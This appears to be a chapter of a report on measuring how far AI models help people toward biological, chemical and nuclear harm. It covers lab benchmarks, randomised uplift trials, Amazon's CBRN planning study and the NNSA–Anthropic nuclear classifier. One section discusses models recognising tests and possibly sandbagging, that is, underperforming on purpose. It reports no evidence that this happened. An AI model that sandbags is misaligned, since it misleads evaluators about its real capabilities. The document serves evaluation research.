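A model may score much higher in a simulated laboratory than in a real one. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports on AI Scientists' Last Exam, a project in which researchers connected seven models to real automated laboratories and ran 4,079 experiments. The tasks were simple chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a target colour. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimising recipes in simulation and 16.46 on the real equipment. On the hardest recipe task, none of 54 runs met the standard. When the researchers introduced a hidden error in the equipment's liquid handling, 12 of 20 affected runs got back to the target. Because these were chemistry tasks, mostly with a limit of 12 attempts, the numbers can't be applied directly to biology. But they are a good reason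 to discount a high score from a simulated laboratory until someone repeats the work in a real one.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 are narrower and test whether a model shows sound everyday judgment when interpreting real laboratory data. Neither was designed to assess weapons risk, but they are relevant because novices find it hard to interpret a failed experiment and decide what to do about it.

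OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on November 6. Its 100 routine tasks use raw material such as microscope images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks rely on images chosen for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DeepTech. OpenAI cautioned that the improvement does not mean a model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. In one task, GPT-6 Astra told two patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it missed some colonies and counted blank spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high.

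*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which the company Gamow Labs published in September, is harder. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older set of biology tests from FutureHouse.) It uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each model received the evidence available at the time and had to say what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three models scored below 30%. The models were much better at identifying what a result was (47% of those criteria, on average) than at choosing or ranking options (21%). None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

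The marking may explain part of what looks like a serious weakness. The criteria follow the laboratory's own decisions, and another competent team might have decided differently. Reilly and colleagues give no human score for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether 41% is poor. Gamow Labs also offers to produce more tasks of this kind for partners, so it has an interest in showing that models still have something to learn.

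In a follow-up experiment, Reilly and colleagues returned to five key decisions that every model had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing the model to evidence it already had without giving away the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. They ran each of these tasks only once, so luck may have played some part. If the result holds up, the models have more useful knowledge than they apply unprompted, and a user who knows where to look can get them to use it. A model would then be more helpful to a trained biologist than to a beginner, and LabBench scores would understate what the biologist could get from it.

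### When every leading model beats the experts

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so well that it no longer usefully distinguishes them. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, making it the second model, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test. The comparison with experts could not measure any further improvement, so it does not distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored nine points higher.

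The raw score of 61% could still rise, but a higher score would not change any decision. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both new models meet its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. They therefore need the corresponding safeguards whether they score 55% or 65% on virology. It is still unclear how close they are to the Critical threshold, and questions about laboratory troubleshooting can't show that.

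Writing harder questions delays saturation for a little while. World-Class Biology has 96 open-answer questions on knowledge that very few people have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. A saturated benchmark is still useful for checking models from smaller developers, or open-weight models, which may be reaching expert level for the first time. For the leading models, evaluators learn more from tests of whole tasks, and most from experiments that measure what people achieve with a model's help.

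### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than it would in ordinary use. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In biology, the worry is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on the tests for OpenAI's High threshold and slightly better overall on those for Critical. He mentions possible sandbagging as a concern but gives no evidence that it happened. Changes this small could have more ordinary causes, such as chance or a change in training.

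The problem affects some results more than others. A model can't fake knowledge it lacks, so sandbagging would make the 61% on virology an underestimate without changing the conclusion. Weak results are harder to trust. The two pandemic experts' verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked creativity is reassuring only if the model was really trying. Refusal tests have a similar weakness, because a model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more often than it would with a real user. Both errors would make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore require more evidence before accepting a low score than a high one, for instance by trying several ways of drawing out the model's best work.

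### What published reports leave out

Readers could easily misread the 61% score if they didn't know that it excludes refusals, that it comes from a version without filters, and how the experts' answers produced the baseline. Model reports often omit such details. To address this, the STREAM reporting standard lists what a developer should disclose about each chemical or biological benchmark.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-documented test met 5 of 19 criteria in the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 of 23 in the report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These counts include criteria that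 the reports met only in part, so the number fully met was lower.

All three reports are more than a year and a half old, and reporting may have improved since. SecureBio published a full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra that covers the assessment's methods and limitations and reviews it against AEF-1, a separate transparency standard. Most of what STREAM's assessors found missing could presumably be published safely, because testers can describe how they marked an answer without printing the question.

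OpenAI withheld the specific results of its exercise with the two pandemic experts, saying that publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a sound reason to withhold them under any reporting standard. As a result, outsiders have only a one-paragraph verdict, which they cannot check, on the question that matters most for OpenAI's highest biological threshold.

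## Do people do better with an AI model than without one?

A human uplift study directly measures how much an AI model helps people do a task, which tests of the model alone can only suggest. Researchers give some people a model, set others the same task without one, and compare how well the two groups do. The best studies are designed like drug trials.

Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model. If participants chose for themselves, the most eager or skilled AI users might pick the model, and any gap in the results could be due to those traits rather than the model. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance apart from their access to the model, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance alone would likely produce. The comparison group normally has internet access, the usual baseline for measuring uplift.

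Graders should not know which group produced the work, because a grader who expects the model to help may score its users more generously. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so those without one may try less hard.

Researchers also choose the main outcome in advance, because a long trial allows dozens of comparisons and some will favour the model by chance. A result usually counts as statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Researchers who made 20 independent comparisons of a useless model would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant result by luck.

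### From written plans to the laboratory

Two early studies, both from January 2024, tested planning on paper. At RAND, a US research organisation, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack, some with one of two AI models and some with the internet alone. Experts judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions that refused some requests, so the result reflects their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

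OpenAI recruited 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 students, and compared those who had GPT-4 and the internet with those who had only the internet. With the model, the PhDs' answers scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and the students' scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence that experts might benefit more than beginners.

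GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and a written plan leaves out the laboratory work. Few studies had gone beyond written plans by 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes those that took people into a laboratory as small, short or both.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five with the internet alone. Three people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

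After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had finished. The paper reports that three people in the other group finished, but its account of the two attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs will rarely be large enough for statistical tests and should focus on recording where and how a model helps.

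### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they may have known some biology already.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices.

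Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and low-risk materials, but no teaching beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. For each of five tasks, they received a goal and had to work out the method and pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. Couriers who did no scoring collected samples under coded names, and the scorers received the two groups' work mixed together. Active Site lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but because of these precautions, the people analysing the results did not yet know which group the change would help.

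Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome in advance, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Together, these tasks represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

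| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Most specialists had expected the models to help much more. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, while virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

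### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.19%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.58%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, meaning that people with models succeeded 0.79 times as often. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to 1.18, and the models would have appeared to help rather than hinder.

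The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the internet group's success rate was 6.6%, this corresponds to success rates with a model of about 1.6% to about 17%. The data are therefore consistent with a model cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

The difference between the groups is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The interval also includes 2, so the trial does not rule out a doubling.

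Active Site expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. It refutes the median forecast that 27% of people with models would succeed, since that would have been about 21 people and only four did. It doesn't refute the proportional gain implied by the same forecasts, because a 2.25-fold increase in success (27 ÷ 12) lies inside the interval.

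### People who got further without finishing

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the main outcome ignores most of what the participants did. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimate that on a typical task of this kind, people with AI would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without it. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, and the analysis puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. (This range and the earlier interval have the same upper limit by coincidence.)

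Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the outcome they had fixed in advance. Still, the evidence on partial progress supports the same conclusion. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that leads early will tend to lead later. Depending on the task, they estimated a probability of 81% to 96% that models helped people get further.

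The clearest benefit was in growing cells. In the model group, 69% of people succeeded, compared with 55% of those without a model, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average, which was a significant difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, also a significant difference. However, excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance created by random assignment, so the comparison that includes everyone is more reliable.

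A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though its size is uncertain. The trial gives little reason to think that mid-2025 models turned many novices into competent laboratory workers.

### Four times as accurate at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, the same month as Active Site's results, reported a far larger effect. Novices answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks at a computer. They had up to 13 hours for the longest of these. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI attempted four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with models beat them on three.

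The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, but in a group of ten, a few people can strongly affect the result. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks either with or without models.

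The multiple also starts from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those figures are rounded and give a ratio of 3.4, so they are only a rough guide. If they are about right, novices with models still got around five in six answers wrong.

Participants in both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why this effect was so much larger than Active Site's. The difference probably lies in the tasks. A model's answer can be the finished product in a computer task, but growing living cells also takes physical work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so some participants would have done better to copy the model's answers.

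The success rate without AI also limits how many times higher the rate with AI can be. Few novices could answer the questions with a search engine, so a large multiple was possible. In Active Site's laboratory, 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied success at that task by only 1.8 (100 ÷ 55).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found a large effect on written work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Their odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (a made-up figure), about 54% would have succeeded with a model, which is 2.7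 times the rate.

AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for a comparison group. The link between use and success may also reflect persistence, since persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of models did not predict success at growing cells. AISI said it aimed to release more of its laboratory findings, but its blog had announced no new laboratory uplift study as of October 26, 2026.

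### What the models got wrong

Assembling DNA was the only task on which the model group had a lower success rate than the internet group. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out why. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right components from a set that Active Site supplied, and a suitable method for joining them. This part of the task needs no laboratory skill.

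The original analysis suggested that most people got past this stage. In the model group, 60 people requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. But many of them had also requested wrong components. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempts, and four more had the right components but the wrong method. Only 29 of the 77 had a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%), whereas the original count had implied a success rate of 12 out of 56 (21%).

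In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice, so bad information probably caused some of what had looked like clumsiness at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and respond better to poorly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

As a rough estimate, if all 77 people in the model group had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, the group would have had about 32 successes at this task instead of 12. Its success rate would have been more than double the internet group's 18%. This estimate is on the high side, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest, and a novice may not follow a model's good advice. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

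Better advice does not show that people get better results, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected, after learning the 2025 results, that only 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. The reanalysis suggests that this forecast may be too low.

### Does tacit knowledge protect us?

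The reanalysis bears on an old argument in biosecurity. Many specialists find it reassuring that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily put into words. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge does.

Active Site's trial offers good support for this view. Participants had a working laboratory, supplies and about 156 hours, and half of them also had models that could outscore most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. Only nine of the 153 participants finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants with models also found them less helpful as the weeks went by. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, so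 much of the information a model could provide is never used in the laboratory.

Even trained scientists find that physical work holds them back. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT of 637 scientists. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. That may reflect a shortage of time and equipment more than of skill, so it supports the argument less strongly than the trial does.

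In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue against relying on this barrier. They say the term "tacit knowledge" covers both basic techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, and expert judgment about unfamiliar failures, which takes years to develop. Basic skills are also common, since US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 alone. They accept that the need for expert judgment is a real barrier for novices, but argue that some forms of misuse wouldn't require it.

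The trial supports them on one important point. More than half of the internet group grew cells with no teacher and no AI, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn the technique from a mentor. The reanalysis also supports them, since many failures at assembling DNA began with a wrong choice made before any bench work.

The figure for degrees is less persuasive, because students have teachers and someone working in secret probably doesn't. The essay and the reanalysis also aren't independent, since both come from SecureBio and Mak is an author of both.

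On this evidence, manual skill is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, at least for simple tasks. More of the novices seem to have been stopped by not knowing what to do or not noticing when advice was wrong. This is more worrying than a lack of manual skill, because a better model can supply some of the missing judgment. It may not supply all of it soon, since Reilly and colleagues found in September 2026 that leading models were still poor at choosing the next experiment. Even so, the fact that these problems stopped novices using 2025 models offers only limited reassurance about later models.

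### Skilled teams and real intent

None of the laboratory trials described here tested experienced biologists. Experts might gain more from a model than novices do because they can spot bad answers and ask better questions, or they might gain less because they have less to learn. Results from OpenAI's 2024 study weakly suggested that experts gain more. In a 2026 planning study by Anthropic, biologists with PhD-level training scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Those results concern written plans, and Active Site's trial suggests that such gains may not carry over to laboratory work.

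An essay by one of the trial's authors for the evaluation group METR (2026) explains why laboratory trials with experts are harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the aim is to make something new, and the research needs closer oversight. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it ran. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the author favours periodic trials, and suggests one about every six months.

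Active Site's trial may understate what a determined novice could do. Participants had eight weeks, could use the models only during sessions, and could not study the tasks at home. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. A determined novice could take a year and learn to use the models better. In other ways the trial was easier than reality. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so participants never had to carry out a whole project.

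The participants were also paid volunteers doing harmless work in the open. They had no reason to want a weapon, so their results can't show whether having a capable model would make anyone more likely to attempt an attack.

The forecasters' estimates reflect that the risk of an outbreak depends on much more than success in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. Part of the reason may be that the estimate includes accidental releases, many of which would have nothing to do with novices.

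## What has been tested for nuclear and radiological weapons?

Public evidence on nuclear weapons is much more limited than on biological ones, mainly because of secrecy. Examiners need to know the right answer to grade a model's response. A virologist can judge advice about a failed experiment and publish how the grading worked. But much of the information needed to judge advice on nuclear weapon design is classified, so a company that asked its own model for such advice might not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident but wrong one.

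Publishing results is also risky, because a government laboratory that announced which of a model's technical answers were right would confirm them for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's consortium, also warns on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that publications on this subject can be hazardous in themselves, and it releases them only after specialists have reviewed them.

American law is another obstacle. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* discusses how the Atomic Energy Act can make information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private person produced it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. A company whose model produced something similar during a test might not be allowed to publish it.

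Governments do much of the testing and rarely publish the results. According to the US Department of Energy, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, leads the US government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. In an October 2024 memorandum, the president directed the department to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test models quickly for these risks in classified and unclassified settings.

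### Claude in a top secret environment

The best-known example is the NNSA's work with Anthropic. In April 2024 the agency's specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting. The specialists later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025.

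Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Outsiders know which models the NNSA tested and when, but not what would have counted as a dangerous answer or whether Claude gave one.

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a filter to pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic says the agency listed signs that separate conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

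Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. To test it without using real conversations, Anthropic generated artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

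### What the 96% measures

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it could determine "with 96% accuracy in testing" when a conversation was likely to cause harm. The exact figure was 96.2%, measured on artificial conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

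About 73% of the conversations in the test set must have been harmful. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful conversations it missed, which made up 5.2% of the harmful conversations and 3.8% of the whole set (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). The harmful share is much lower in real use, because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a chatbot has an innocent reason.

Dangerous conversations are so rare in real use that the filter's usefulness depends heavily on how often it flags harmless ones, and the test measured this less well. If there were 300 artificial conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance (0.99⁸⁰) of flagging none of those 80.

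If dangerous conversations are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users had a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics and 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones but also flag 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alerts would be false.

Anthropic found false alarms once it began using the classifier on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, in which an AI system summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. Those prompts were deliberately alarming, so they are weak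 evidence about how it would handle someone who hid their purpose.

The 96% measures how accurately the classifier labels conversations, not Claude's abilities. A classifier could label every conversation correctly whether or not the model knew how to design a weapon. The test didn't measure uplift either, because nobody in it was trying to use the answers.

### Is there anything to filter?

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the journalist Gault (October 2025) asked whether the filter would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the exercise is largely for show. According to the institute, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "a magic trick and security theater".

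Khlaaf argues that a language model is limited by its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them and the filter is pointless. On that view, Anthropic would be taking credit for preventing something that could not have happened.

Anthropic's answer, already given when it announced the filter, is mainly about future models. It said that as models become more capable, developers need to watch whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge, and that the physics behind reactors can also be used for weapons. If that is right, a company can reasonably build the monitoring before it has a model that needs it.

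Khlaaf's premise is plausible, but it doesn't settle the question. Phillips had no access to secrets either. A paper design is far from a working weapon, but the government's reaction suggests that public facts can be sensitive when combined. Models are also getting better at working things out for themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports improvements in "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". The best evidence would be whether the NNSA's testers ever got Claude to produce something useful that isn't in public sources, but that result is secret.

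### Guarded material as the main obstacle

Another objection to such filters is that, even if a model did know something dangerous, knowledge may not be a malicious actor's main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) identifies access to high-quality nuclear material as the "principal bottleneck", ahead of hazardous knowledge. The paper came out of workshops that the Forum ran in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation for specialists in AI and nuclear security. It suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear facilities may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do.

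Nuclear facilities rely on several independent layers of protection, so an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. The most sensitive material gets the strictest protection.

Information still matters, though, because security depends partly on keeping protective measures secret from potential attackers. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety and operations. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this openness may have been less risky when people often had to request information and piece it together by hand, which AI could make much faster. The most sensitive questions might therefore be about security rather than weapon design. Anthropic described its filter as looking for conversations about weapons development, so even a perfect filter of that kind could miss questions about security.

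The argument about guarded material is also strongest for groups that would have to steal the material. The workshops did not cover how a model might help a state's engineers produce their own material, and a study of novices could not measure that help.

### The partnership and government testing in 2026

In early 2026 a dispute over military uses of Claude put the NNSA partnership in doubt. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of the model. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump then directed federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. In March the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The dispute was unrelated to the findings of the nuclear tests, but voluntary testing depends on good relations between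 a company and a government.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card has sections on tests for chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones, which the company had dropped from its thresholds in February. The US government's newest scheme for classified testing, set up by a June 2026 executive order, focuses on models' cyber capabilities instead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

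### Amazon's study of all four kinds of weapon

In July 2026, Amazon, whose threshold covers all four CBRN types, published a much more detailed study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026). More than 500 novices, each working in one of the four domains, wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with or without access to a pre-release AI model that the paper doesn't name.

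Amazon wanted participants who knew enough to follow technical advice but weren't specialists. For the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants had passed at least one relevant college-level course but hadn't completed a degree in the subject. The nuclear domain required no coursework, because ordinary physics courses teach little about weapons. Gupta and colleagues excluded experts, reasoning that they can already plan such attacks.

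Participants in each domain worked in three groups of roughly equal size:

- The control group planned with internet search and no model.
- The model group had the model from the start.
- The crossover group planned with internet search on one day and revised the same plans with the model on a second day.

This design separates two kinds of help. Comparing the model group's plans with all the plans written using only search shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch. Comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps people improve a plan they already have. The second comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, and people who return to their work on another day may improve it anyway.

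Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. At least two technical specialists and two operations specialists, such as people with long experience in intelligence or law enforcement, reviewed each plan. If their scores differed widely, another expert reviewed it. The reviewers rated the accuracy and completeness of each part on an 11-point scale and estimated the chances of success as percentages.

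### A rule with two conditions

Before the study, Amazon defined "material uplift" as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the measure's full range. That means one point on the 11-point scale, or 10 percentage points on a percentage scale. A rise in average accuracy from 4.0 to 4.9 would therefore not count, even if it were statistically significant.

The size condition excludes differences that a large study can detect but that are too small to matter. Gupta and colleagues also made the significance test stricter because they were comparing many measures. If they had made 20 comparisons (an invented number), each would have had to be significant at the 0.25% level instead of the usual 5%, to keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 5%.

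At least one measure had to meet both conditions, for plans written from scratch as well as for revised plans. The rule is strict about the evidence for any one measure, but lenient in requiring a clear improvement in only one part of the plan.

Amazon's other criteria included whether experts rated at least 10% of the model's instruction as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, and whether the plans seemed reliable enough, judged against how often real plots had succeeded. Only the radiological domain met every criterion.

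| Domain | Plans made with the model | Rated expert level or better | Material uplift | Reliability criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No | Half met |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No | Not met |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes | Met |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No | Not met |

Amazon set a different threshold for each domain, so the last column doesn't rank the domains by danger. Each threshold was the share of known plots in which someone released an agent, which was 55% for chemical weapons (214 of 387) and 7% for radiological ones (3 of 42). The chemical plans fell well short of the chemical threshold but would have passed the radiological one. None of the 42 radiological plots caused 100 or more casualties.

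Gupta and colleagues don't explain why the radiological domain stood out, and they made finding out a high priority. One guess, which the study didn't test, is that a radiological weapon needs neither fissile material nor a nuclear explosion, so the quality of a written plan may depend more on the kind of general technical knowledge a model has.

The biological result contrasts with the large gains on written biology tasks that Zhang and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute found, but those studies measured success at narrower tasks and used different models. Under Amazon's rule, a detectable difference is not enough to count as material uplift. A domain without material uplift may still have had some uplift that was too small to count, or that groups of fewer than 50 people could not establish.

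### Why expert-level instruction didn't mean uplift

Enough of the model's instruction reached expert level to meet Amazon's criterion in all four domains, but only one domain showed material uplift. These results can differ because Gupta and colleagues judged the level of instruction only from work done with the model, but measured uplift by comparing that work with what people managed without it.

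Experts rated the chemical and radiological plans at expert level or above in 69% and 68% of ratings, respectively, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Suppose 65% of the ratings for chemical plans written with internet search were also at that level (an invented figure). The model would then have given very good instruction, but in things that people could already find for themselves.

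The criteria also differ in how much a few excellent plans count. A domain passes the expert-level test if at least 10% of the ratings are high enough, and the biological domain passed with 19%. Uplift depends on the average across all the plans. If a model raised one plan in ten by three points on the 11-point scale and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 0.3 points, below the one point that Amazon required.

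The average is therefore a questionable guide to rare, extreme risks. A developer might reasonably worry more about a model that makes a few people very capable than about one that makes everyone slightly more capable. Amazon's expert-level criterion could identify the first kind of model, but without a comparison group it can't show that the model made the difference. Counting how many people in each group produced an excellent plan would address both problems, although measuring a rare outcome precisely would take a large study.

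Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level teaching is now a basic ability of models like this one and doesn't distinguish one domain from another. If so, a system card that reports only that a model can teach at an expert level gives little information about how much the model adds to the risk.

### What the nuclear exercise left out

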